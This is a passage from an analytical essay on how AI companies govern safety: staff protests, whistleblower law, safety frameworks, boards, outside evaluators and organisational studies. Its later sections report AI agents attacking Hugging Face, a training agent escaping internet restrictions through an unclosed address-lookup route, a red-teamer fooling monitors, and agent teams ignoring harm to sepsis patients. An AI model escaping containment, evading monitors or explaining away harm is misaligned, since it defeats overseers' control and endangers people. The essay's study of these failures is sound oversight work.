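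Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Unlike an engineer objecting to a manager, employees and employers were together asking a third party to help with a problem that none of them could solve alone.

Such broad support required mild wording. Mowshowitz approved of this trade-off in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi. Nate Soares objected there that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of hacked companies when many signatories meant human extinction. By the post's rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI division.

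akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. Of the 1,134, 267 had withheld their names. Some may just have wanted to avoid abuse online, but it is notable that almost a quarter preferred not to be seen signing a letter that their own leaders supported.

### What changed in public and inside the companies

A protest can transform public debate without changing what a company does, so the table separates the two.

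| Event | Effect on public debate | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Leike resigns, May 2024 | His post reached about 6 million views | OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its work elsewhere. It set up a safety committee the same month |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | It showed that many staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Neither is known to have slowed down because of it |
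| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited his concerns | Four days later, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access |

The figure for Leike comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), who attributes Coxon's much larger audience to the colleagues who confirmed his account. Safety researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and one who left Anthropic in February 2026 drew only about a million views. Paddo's explanation is plausible, though the summer's hacking incidents had also made the public more receptive. If paddo is right, people who leave and people who stay can have more influence together than either group would alone.

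After Coxon left, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This is the best candidate for a decision that a resignation changed. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two other reasons for acting, that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company is also unlikely to devise such an arrangement in four days, so at most the resignation probably brought the announcement forward.

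A chief executive can fairly easily accept a critic's description of the danger and still reject the remedy. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

The timing of the July letter is misleading too. OpenAI paused some training at about that time, but Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August 28, Nolan reports, the company was training a new model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

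Publicity can quickly make a company drop a policy that is embarrassing to defend and easy to give up. In May 2024, journalists revealed that former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms within about a week. A company would give up far more by slowing the development of its main product, and there is no clear evidence yet that a resignation has made one do so.

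### What departures do to the staff who remain

Departures also change who remains to object. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried about its plans. If half of those 20 leave, along with a tenth of the others, 82 people remain and ten of them are very worried. The share has fallen from 20% to 12%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the remaining staff would make the company look safer than before.

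Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 after losing hope during the November 2023 board crisis. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up", and he warned those who stayed about groupthink, since the majority and the company's incentives shape which views seem reasonable. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. The count is one former employee's estimate, and some people may have left for other reasons.

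Staff who stay may agree with the company, argue with it in private, or keep quiet to protect their jobs, and an outsider cannot tell which. A worried researcher therefore has a hard choice, because leaving makes the remaining staff less cautious on average, while staying lets the company cite the researcher's presence as a sign that all is well.

Departures can also move worried people from one company to another. Leike was among Anthropic's signatories in July 2026, and a far higher share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Some of that gap probably reflects who joined and who left, although signing must also have been easier for staff whose chief executive had signed. If cautious researchers gather at one company, its safety may improve while its rivals lose the people most likely to object.

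But the most worried staff do not always leave. Hubinger and Marks stayed and spoke under their own names, and if Marks is right, senior staff at Anthropic are still worried. The selection effect is strongest where cautious people see no prospect of influence, so a company can weaken it by letting some objections change its decisions.

### What protects people who object

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They accused AI companies of retaliating against people who speak out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements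 that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

California adopted part of this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people. These employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who reported monthly updates, and inform directors of the reports every quarter.

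The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not protect a researcher like Coxon who trains models. It also does not list journalists or independent evaluators among those who may receive a report. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they have reason to think that the company has broken a law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. They may go to the authorities without first telling their employer, and may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. If a company punishes someone who has made a protected report, it has to prove it had another reason. But an employee who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to build may have no breach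 to report.

These laws mainly support the third premise. They can make speaking up less risky, but apart from requiring that directors hear about reports, they do little to make a company change its decision. Kelsey could refuse an application, whereas a protected employee can only warn someone who may not act on the warning.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) recounts an October 1, 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

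ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave few details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

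Outsiders cannot tell who is right. AI companies have real secrets, such as security weaknesses an attacker could use, and a sincere concern for safety does not entitle an employee to share them. But "sensitive information" can also include facts that are merely embarrassing, and an outside investigation is of little use if staff are forbidden to discuss those facts with the investigators. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing the policy and showing that it treated other staff who shared similar material the same way. METR could say what it received and whether it needed it.

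The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff who deal with outside evaluators now know they can be fired for a mistake about what to share, and unless they know exactly what the three did wrong, it is safest for them to share less.

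## What rules, boards and outside checks add, and how they fail

People who doubt that good staff are enough usually propose better rules, a stronger board or outside inspectors. These remedies should be judged the same way as hiring, by whether organisations that adopt them do less harm. Some of the best evidence again comes from surgery, because hospitals count deaths and many adopted the same rule within a few years.

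### One checklist, two results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world, including ones in Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team stops three times during an operation while someone reads the items aloud, and the team confirms, for example, who the patient is, where they will cut, and that no sponge has been left inside.

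Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. The province had told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
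| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, while the change in Ontario was small enough to be chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of almost half.

The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that Ontario's teams had probably not really used the checklist, although their hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. At the eight hospitals, local leaders promoted the checklist and observers recorded what teams did, but the share of patients who received all six basic precautions the researchers tracked still rose only from 34% to 57%.

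The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist can work, but a government cannot get the benefit just by requiring hospitals to report that they use it.

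### The Navy's submarine programme

The US Navy has kept one set of safety rules working for more than 60 years. In April 1963 its submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst. Before the dive, inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's joints with ultrasound, and about 14% were below standard.

The Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out or let a flooding submarine reach the surface. The Navy requires physical evidence, such as a test result, that each of these parts meets its specification, and does not accept an engineer's confidence as a substitute.

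SUBSAFE also divides authority, as the engineer Nancy Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A programme manager controls the money and the schedule, but can choose only among options that a separate group of engineers has approved. Another office, independent of both, checks compliance. The manager therefore cannot grant an exception to get a submarine back to sea.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines in accidents, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has lost only one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had never received full SUBSAFE certification. Better submarines and better training probably account for some of the improvement, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

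AI companies would find this hard to copy. The Navy can list every valve and weld that keeps the sea out, but nobody can yet list the parts of a model that keep it from misbehaving. The companies could, however, list the network connections around a test environment, and those connections failed in July 2026.

### How a rule stops working

Even SUBSAFE's evidence can be false. From 1985 to 2017, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma that cast steel for submarine hulls falsified test results for at least 240 batches, according to the US Department of Justice. She told investigators she thought one of the required tests, at −100°F, was "stupid". The paperwork appeared to be in order until a colleague in the laboratory noticed altered records. Enforcing a rule through records gives people a reason to make the records look good, and Ontario's checklists may have had a milder form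 of this problem.

Exceptions can be just as damaging when people record them honestly. NASA had a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of the damaged O-rings, and waived it for six flights in a row. The procedure worked as designed, in that someone had to sign each waiver, but the manager who signed them was also responsible for keeping the boosters flying.

AI companies wrote their most important safety rules themselves, so they can also change them. By contrast, a surgeon in Toronto cannot repeal a provincial requirement, and a submarine captain cannot rewrite SUBSAFE.

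### What a safety framework does

A company's safety framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and which safeguards it must have in place before work continues. OpenAI's framework, for example, has two main levels: a model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches "High", and even during development if it reaches "Critical".

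Twelve companies had published such policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Like an error budget, a framework is meant to set the criteria for halting before anyone has a stake in a particular launch.

Staff still have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but by the time one finished, the company had a more powerful model.

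The framework did change what Anthropic built. The company says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some of the best evidence for the "race to the top". But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's risk report that month disclosed a gap in these filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so a safeguard can be weaker in practice than on paper without anyone having lied.

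### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues against one developer pausing alone, mainly because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also cites slow government action and future safeguards that no company could build alone. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.

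thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, are more sympathetic. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, in a footnote, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But they also say that the company let people believe the promise was binding.

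Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first, then came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have honoured. A promise to stop if a model is found to have crossed a threshold can also distort the evidence, because everyone who works on that finding has a reason to hope for a different answer. The new policy weakens that incentive by making the consequences of the finding less severe, but this also makes the finding less likely to slow the company down.

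Anthropic said the situation that worried it had "not yet arisen", which means the company gave up the rule before ever having to pause under it. Nobody can now learn whether its staff and leaders would have kept the promise when doing so was hard.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the reports at first but became more favourable because the August one revealed alarming facts that the company had no duty to disclose. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

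The chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear afterwards, and their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with other companies' models. An outside firm reviews Anthropic about once a year, but only for "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Ontario's hospitals could have passed a similar review.

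The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. A rule about fast-moving technology goes out of date quickly, so frequent changes are not a bad sign in themselves. But the people a rule restrains should not also be the main ones deciding when it is out of date.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

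A board can in principle stop a chief executive from doing this. OpenAI's board was designed to be unusually strong. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote on the board.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him.

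More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

The board had the legal power to make the dismissal, and no court overturned it. But OpenAI was worth little without its staff, who could all move to a rival within a week. To hold out, the directors would have had to accept that OpenAI might collapse. Its staff would then have been building the same technology at Microsoft, under a board that didn't have OpenAI's mission.

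The staff had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But they had been given almost no reason for the dismissal, so an employee who cared only about safety could have signed in good faith. A law firm hired by the new board to investigate concluded that a breakdown in trust caused the dismissal, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The firm's tie to the board is a reason for caution, but if its conclusion was right, the crisis did not test whether a board can block a dangerous model.

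The directors might have done better to use a smaller power, such as refusing to approve one launch until tests are complete. That gives staff much less reason to revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive, which forces everyone to take sides. A board also needs to explain its decisions to the people whose cooperation it depends on.

### OpenAI stops training twice

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most important work, and the order of events helps explain why. The dates come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later statements and press reports.

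| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July | After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | It decided that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical" at hacking, and required more monitoring |
| August 28 | It restarted its largest training run, which it had held back for longer |
| September 1 | It announced that Astra was "Critical" |
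| September 20 | An agent in training got past the internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot |
| September 25 | It announced a second pause |
| October 1 | It resumed training |

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and the evidence about Astra. The attack came first, and the pause had already begun when the company decided on August 7 that Astra might be "Critical". An accident therefore seems to have started the pause, while the framework helped to shape and perhaps prolong it.

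The framework still mattered, because it obliged OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development once the company applied its most serious label to its own model. OpenAI did this for the first time in *Path to Astra* (2026), although it could have argued that the evidence was unclear. It also accepted a large amount of extra computing, estimating that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its first pause, on August 18, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down.

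OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and 23 days after it restarted the large training run, an agent reached the internet again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that the August improvements were not enough. The company had assumed that its models could not reach the live internet, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The agent got out through the system that translates web addresses, which OpenAI had not fully closed off.

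The monitoring worked better than the response. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's month-old 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped it much sooner. In this first serious case under the rule, either the alarm did not reach staff properly or they overran the limit by two hours.

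OpenAI then stopped nearly all work that let its most capable models use tools, although the agent had only queried a chatbot. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In early July, it had resumed hacking tests two days after finding an intruder, and had paused work broadly only after its agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests the company had become quicker to stop.

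Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Some online commenters wondered whether OpenAI might use safety as an excuse for a training run that was going badly. No public evidence supports that, but only someone with access to the run could rule it out.

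### Evaluators inside the companies

What outside evaluators find depends heavily on how much access they get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check its facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

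Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR could not have reached either finding by reading documents alone.

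From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews, and that METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

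Anthropic's February policy set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of past progress into one. In its public report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

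Anthropic's public sentence was literally true of that indicator, and the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean "still some way off". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Careful people can make small, convenient simplifications like this without noticing, and an outsider with access to the private figures caught this one.

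The correction came about twelve weeks after the original report, and METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable aim, but the removal prevents other experts from checking METR's reasoning. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement mainly because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

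### Europe's code and the safety ratings

AI companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to specify who is responsible for each serious risk, who oversees the work and who independently checks it, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

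It also asks for a "healthy risk culture". Signs include leaders who take the framework seriously, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. Companies can also point to anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These surveys come close to measuring safety climate, but the researchers who measured it in other industries could not punish a bad result. Once a regulator reads the survey, managers have a reason to want good answers, and staff with shares may want to give them. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an outside body run the survey and comparing its results with the number of concerns staff reported.

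Ratings are meant to sum up a company's safety in a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

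The panel looked at 35 indicators, including published frameworks, whistleblowing policies, answers to a questionnaire, and models' scores on public safety tests. These are mostly things a company says or publishes, so it can raise its grade by disclosing more, which is useful in itself. The index did not include how often agents escaped test environments, because no company published that. Seven months later, agents from one of the two top-rated companies attacked Hugging Face, and the other company was searching its records for break-ins by its own agents. The index may still have ranked the companies correctly, but nobody has compared the grades with rates of harm.

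## What happens when the same staff work under a different organisation

AI companies differ in both their staff and their rules, so comparing their safety records cannot show which matters more. A few studies get closer to an answer by looking at roughly the same workers in different organisations. The best known is about a car factory.

### The Fremont car plant

General Motors ran a plant in Fremont, California, from 1963 until closing it in 1982. Two years later it reopened the plant as a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing), and Toyota took charge of production. For *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, Adler (1992) interviewed managers, workers and union officials there. About 85% of the hourly workers NUMMI hired in its first 20 months had worked at the plant before it closed, including all the union's leaders.

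| | Old plant | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 43.1 | 20.8 |
| Reliability rating from Consumer Reports | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Absenteeism | 20–25% | 2.5–4% |
| Formal complaints by workers | Over 700 unresolved at closure | About 30 in four years |

NUMMI did almost as well as the Toyota plant in Japan that it copied, where a car took 18 hours to build. The old workforce could therefore build good cars, and lazy or careless workers were mostly not to blame for the old plant's poor record.

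Toyota changed so much at once that nobody can say which change mattered most. It brought its own car, which was easier to build. After adjustment for differences in the cars and the automation, hourly workers' time per car fell by about a third instead of half. NUMMI also replaced more than 80 job categories with one for production workers, organised them into small teams that wrote their own work standards, and promised not to lay anyone off except in a severe crisis. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that new workers received more than 250 hours of training in six months, when a typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 in a year.

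Workers in traditional GM factories were not allowed to stop the assembly line. At NUMMI, any worker who saw a problem could pull a cord to call the team leader, and the line stopped if they could not fix the problem within 60 seconds. This resembles the rule that lets any sailor halt flights on an aircraft carrier. Toyota's managers had argued over whether Americans would pull the cord just to get a rest, but they installed it, and the plant became the most productive car assembly plant in the country.

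The staff were not quite the same either. Only about a third of the 5,700 people laid off in 1982 came back, and applicants had to pass three days of tests. Adler doubts this selection explains much, because NUMMI rehired well-known militants, and many of those who never applied had probably found other work more easily. Two years of unemployment may also have made people more eager to keep their jobs. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, accepted this but pointed out that many other plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement. He thought the workers would have gone back to their old ways if the old managers had come back.

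The fall in absenteeism is the weakest evidence of a change in attitude. NUMMI stopped distinguishing between excused and unexcused absences, gave a written warning after three in 90 days, and dismissed people who kept missing work, more than 80 of them by the time of Adler's interviews.

NUMMI's system was excellent at catching faults in cars, but it did not protect the people building them until somebody outside the company objected. In 1993, regulators cited the company for paying too little attention to ergonomics, the physical strain of the work, when it introduced a new model. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) found that the next introduction, two years later, went better. The paper suggests that managers are more likely to find safety worthwhile when they depend on workers' involvement and also face a strong union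 and strong regulators.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

NUMMI's workers had aged, lost their jobs and been retrained since they last worked at the plant. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons, about 30% of whom operated at more than one hospital in a typical quarter. It covers every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Most of the surgeons were contractors, while the nurses and technicians who worked with them were usually employees of a single hospital.

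The researchers tested whether a surgeon's recent practice helped patients at every hospital or only at the one where the surgeon had done it. For each operation, they estimated the odds that the patient would die in hospital, allowing for the patient's illness and the earlier death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. If a surgeon had done ten more operations at the same hospital in the previous quarter, the odds of death were about 10% lower. With ten more operations at other hospitals, the odds were less than 1% lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

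One surgeon lost one of 143 patients at one hospital and five of 74 at another. Huckman and Pisano chose such examples because they are stark, and luck plays a large part in numbers this small. Across the state, they estimated that treating all of these surgeons' patients at each surgeon's main hospital would prevent about 12 of 598 deaths a year. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the differences between the best and worst surgeons in Michigan's skill ratings.

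Nobody assigned surgeons to hospitals at random, so good results at a hospital may have led surgeons to take more patients there. A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may also get its best nurses. The researchers tried to allow for this influence by including each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Practice at the hospital still mattered, but the difference between the effects of practice there and elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. The version published in 2006, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary. A later study of 71 heart and chest surgeons, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, also found that experience with a particular procedure was partly tied to the organisation where the surgeon gained it.

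If skill is only partly portable, an AI company that hires a rival's best safety engineer gets less than it might expect. The engineer brings general knowledge of how models fail, but does not yet know which of the new company's alarms are usually false, who designed a test, or whom to call when the test goes wrong. Huckman and Pisano also advise companies not to spread skilled people across too many projects. An engineer who reviews ten test environments for a day each may miss problems that someone who knew one of them well would notice.

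### The same AI model alone and in a team

Researchers can run the same AI model as often as they like and change only the organisation around it, which they cannot do with a surgeon. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and an untreated patient with sepsis would die. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would reach 95%, would bring the average to $1,445 even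 if everyone else were discharged. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, who could not message one another. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, making its detection rate 59 percentage points lower.

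Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the teams. They gave some teams a group chat and had members of others review each other's work. In some, they made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. In others, the manager first wrote a document saying what the finished system must do to be safe. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the plain team.

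| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6 | 10 | −1 | 11 | 5 |

Only the combination of document and lead worked reliably. The group chat helped only the two strongest models. Reviews did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gap also remained when every programmer was told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is roughly what a company does when it says that safety is everyone's job.

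The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but it shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

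This explanation is less certain than the finding that teams did worse. The researchers assigned the arrangements, but they could not control whether an agent noticed harm. They also used another AI model to read the agents' records and told it beforehand how each program had turned out, so it may have looked harder for bad behaviour where the result was bad. The model had to support each judgment with a quotation, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

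The task also defines "safety" narrowly, as missing few cases, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score despite costing four times the target. A team that missed more cases may have been taking its budget more seriously, and a hospital would care about that too. But it would almost certainly not want to save money by letting so many more patients die.

The second programming task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap than before. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent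 did, but adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps.

The importance of the model varied just as much. In the sepsis task, the choice of model accounted for 5% of the variation in safety scores, and the way the agents were organised accounted for 16%. In the news task, the model accounted for 24% and the organisation for 6%. A company that ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to change its model or its organisation.

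### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan's agents all had the same goal, but many real agents will act for different people who share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation in 77 scenarios with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each scenario was run both with a separate agent for each person and with a single agent that served everyone.

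In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. As teams of another model, Sonnet 5, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and the average number per team fell from 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams also had different jobs to do, which may explain part of the fall.

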